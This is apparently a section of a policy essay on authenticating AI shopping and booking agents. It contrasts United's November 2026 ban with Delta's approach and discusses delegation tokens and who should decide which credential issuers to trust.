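Site owners also have good reasons to control agents' access. They pay for the servers, and an agent can run hundreds of searches in the time a person takes to run one. They also have to deal with the customer when an agent buys the wrong thing. DataDome has counted impostors using the names of well-known agents, so it's reasonable to ask for proof of identity. Without signed names, a site that wants to control automated traffic has to guess from behaviour which visitors are agents, and it sometimes blocks real people. A list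 of approved agents might therefore let in some that the site would otherwise have refused.

The usefulness of authentication depends largely on why a site refuses an agent. A site can deal with an agent that overloads its servers by setting a limit that applies to everyone, but proof of identity won't help if the site objects to having a rival between itself and its customers.

### United and Delta

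United Airlines gave security and regulatory reasons when it restricted outside agents on 11 November 2026. The airline warned, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, that sharing passwords with an assistant could expose personal information and lead to unwanted purchases or account changes. It also said that automated check-in might break federal rules, because passengers must personally confirm that their bags contain no banned items.

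A day earlier, chief executive Scott Kirby had put it differently, saying, "I don't want to create another middleman," as quoted from the Wall Street Journal in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Airline analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United probably also wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated searches. Aviation Week describes a wider commercial fear that airlines will lose influence over prices and loyalty schemes if agents control the booking.

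Delta has been less strict. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Bloomberg that the airline can identify agents when they arrive and will answer those looking for fares. Using Lisa as an example of a customer, he said, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is," as quoted in Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. According to Asianet Newsable's *DAL Stock Heads For Red Week*, he wants to learn what agents are doing before deciding how to work with them.

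| Question | United | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| May an outside agent search for fares? | Not on United's site or app without permission | Yes, according to Bastian |
| May it book? | Only with United's prior written permission | Bastian gave no general rule |
| Is the customer's consent enough? | No | Delta allows only what it knows the customer wants |

Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the ban covers even assistants working under the traveller's supervision, and that United has not yet announced an agreement with any outside agent. The ban exempts ordinary browsers, search engines and accessibility tools. But a blind traveller might use an AI agent as an accessibility tool, which would seem to fall under both the ban and the exemption.

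Travel Noire writes that United will cancel agents' bookings without notice, whereas Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, says that United has reserved the right to do so. Both say that United will honour bookings made before 11 November.

Authenticated delegation could address most of United's stated security worries. With a delegation token like the one South and colleagues propose, the traveller wouldn't have to share a password. A mandate could set a spending limit and exclude frequent-flyer miles, and the passenger could confirm the contents of their bags on their own phone. Delta could use the same token to verify that Lisa had authorised this agent to make this booking, which is the link Bastian says is missing.

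None of this would make Kirby want another middleman. A signed name might even help United enforce its ban, and agents that identify themselves would then lose access first, because they are easier to block than agents that imitate a person using a browser.

Other companies are choosing partners one by one. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, while Walmart has made a deal with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from customer accounts a month before United acted, and that Airbnb plans to release its own travel agent in 2027. An independent developer has little to offer in such negotiations.

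The bans affect few people for now. Bastian called the number of agents "quite modest", and United has reportedly detected few bookings by them. According to Engadget, agents arranged 504 of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween, or fewer than two in a million. At that volume, the bans have probably done customers little harm, but companies also have little evidence of how much harm agents would do if allowed in.

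### Who keeps the list of issuers?

Competition among issuers would relieve some of these problems. The volunteer could leave an issuer that charged too much or kept too many records. No single company would see every agent's activity, and one issuer's refusal wouldn't keep an agent off every service.

It also reduces privacy, because a DAA proof hides a chip only among the others its issuer has approved. If 10,000 chips are spread evenly over 20 issuers, knowing the issuer narrows the possible chips from 10,000 to 500.

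The larger difficulty is that someone still has to decide which issuers to trust. Many authorities compete to issue website certificates, for example, but a handful of browser makers decide which authorities to trust. When they dropped DigiNotar, its certificates became useless. A small service that wants to accept agents is unlikely to investigate 20 issuers, so it will probably copy the list of a large cloud or security company.

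Doing without a list of issuers would be worse, because nobody could remove an issuer that failed to do its checks. When agents pay for their own credentials, the issuer with the easiest checks may attract the most customers. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often failed to carry out the checks it advertised, and the economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

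Competition among issuers moves much of their power to whoever keeps the list of accepted issuers. That may still be an improvement, because the list keeper doesn't need to see any agent's requests and can publish its rules. The danger is greatest when the list keeper also sells agents or issues credentials, since it can then exclude rivals and give security as the reason. An independent body with written criteria and an appeals process would be safer. The registry can also limit the list's effect by letting agents from unlisted issuers use the test area and requiring a listed issuer only for public releases.
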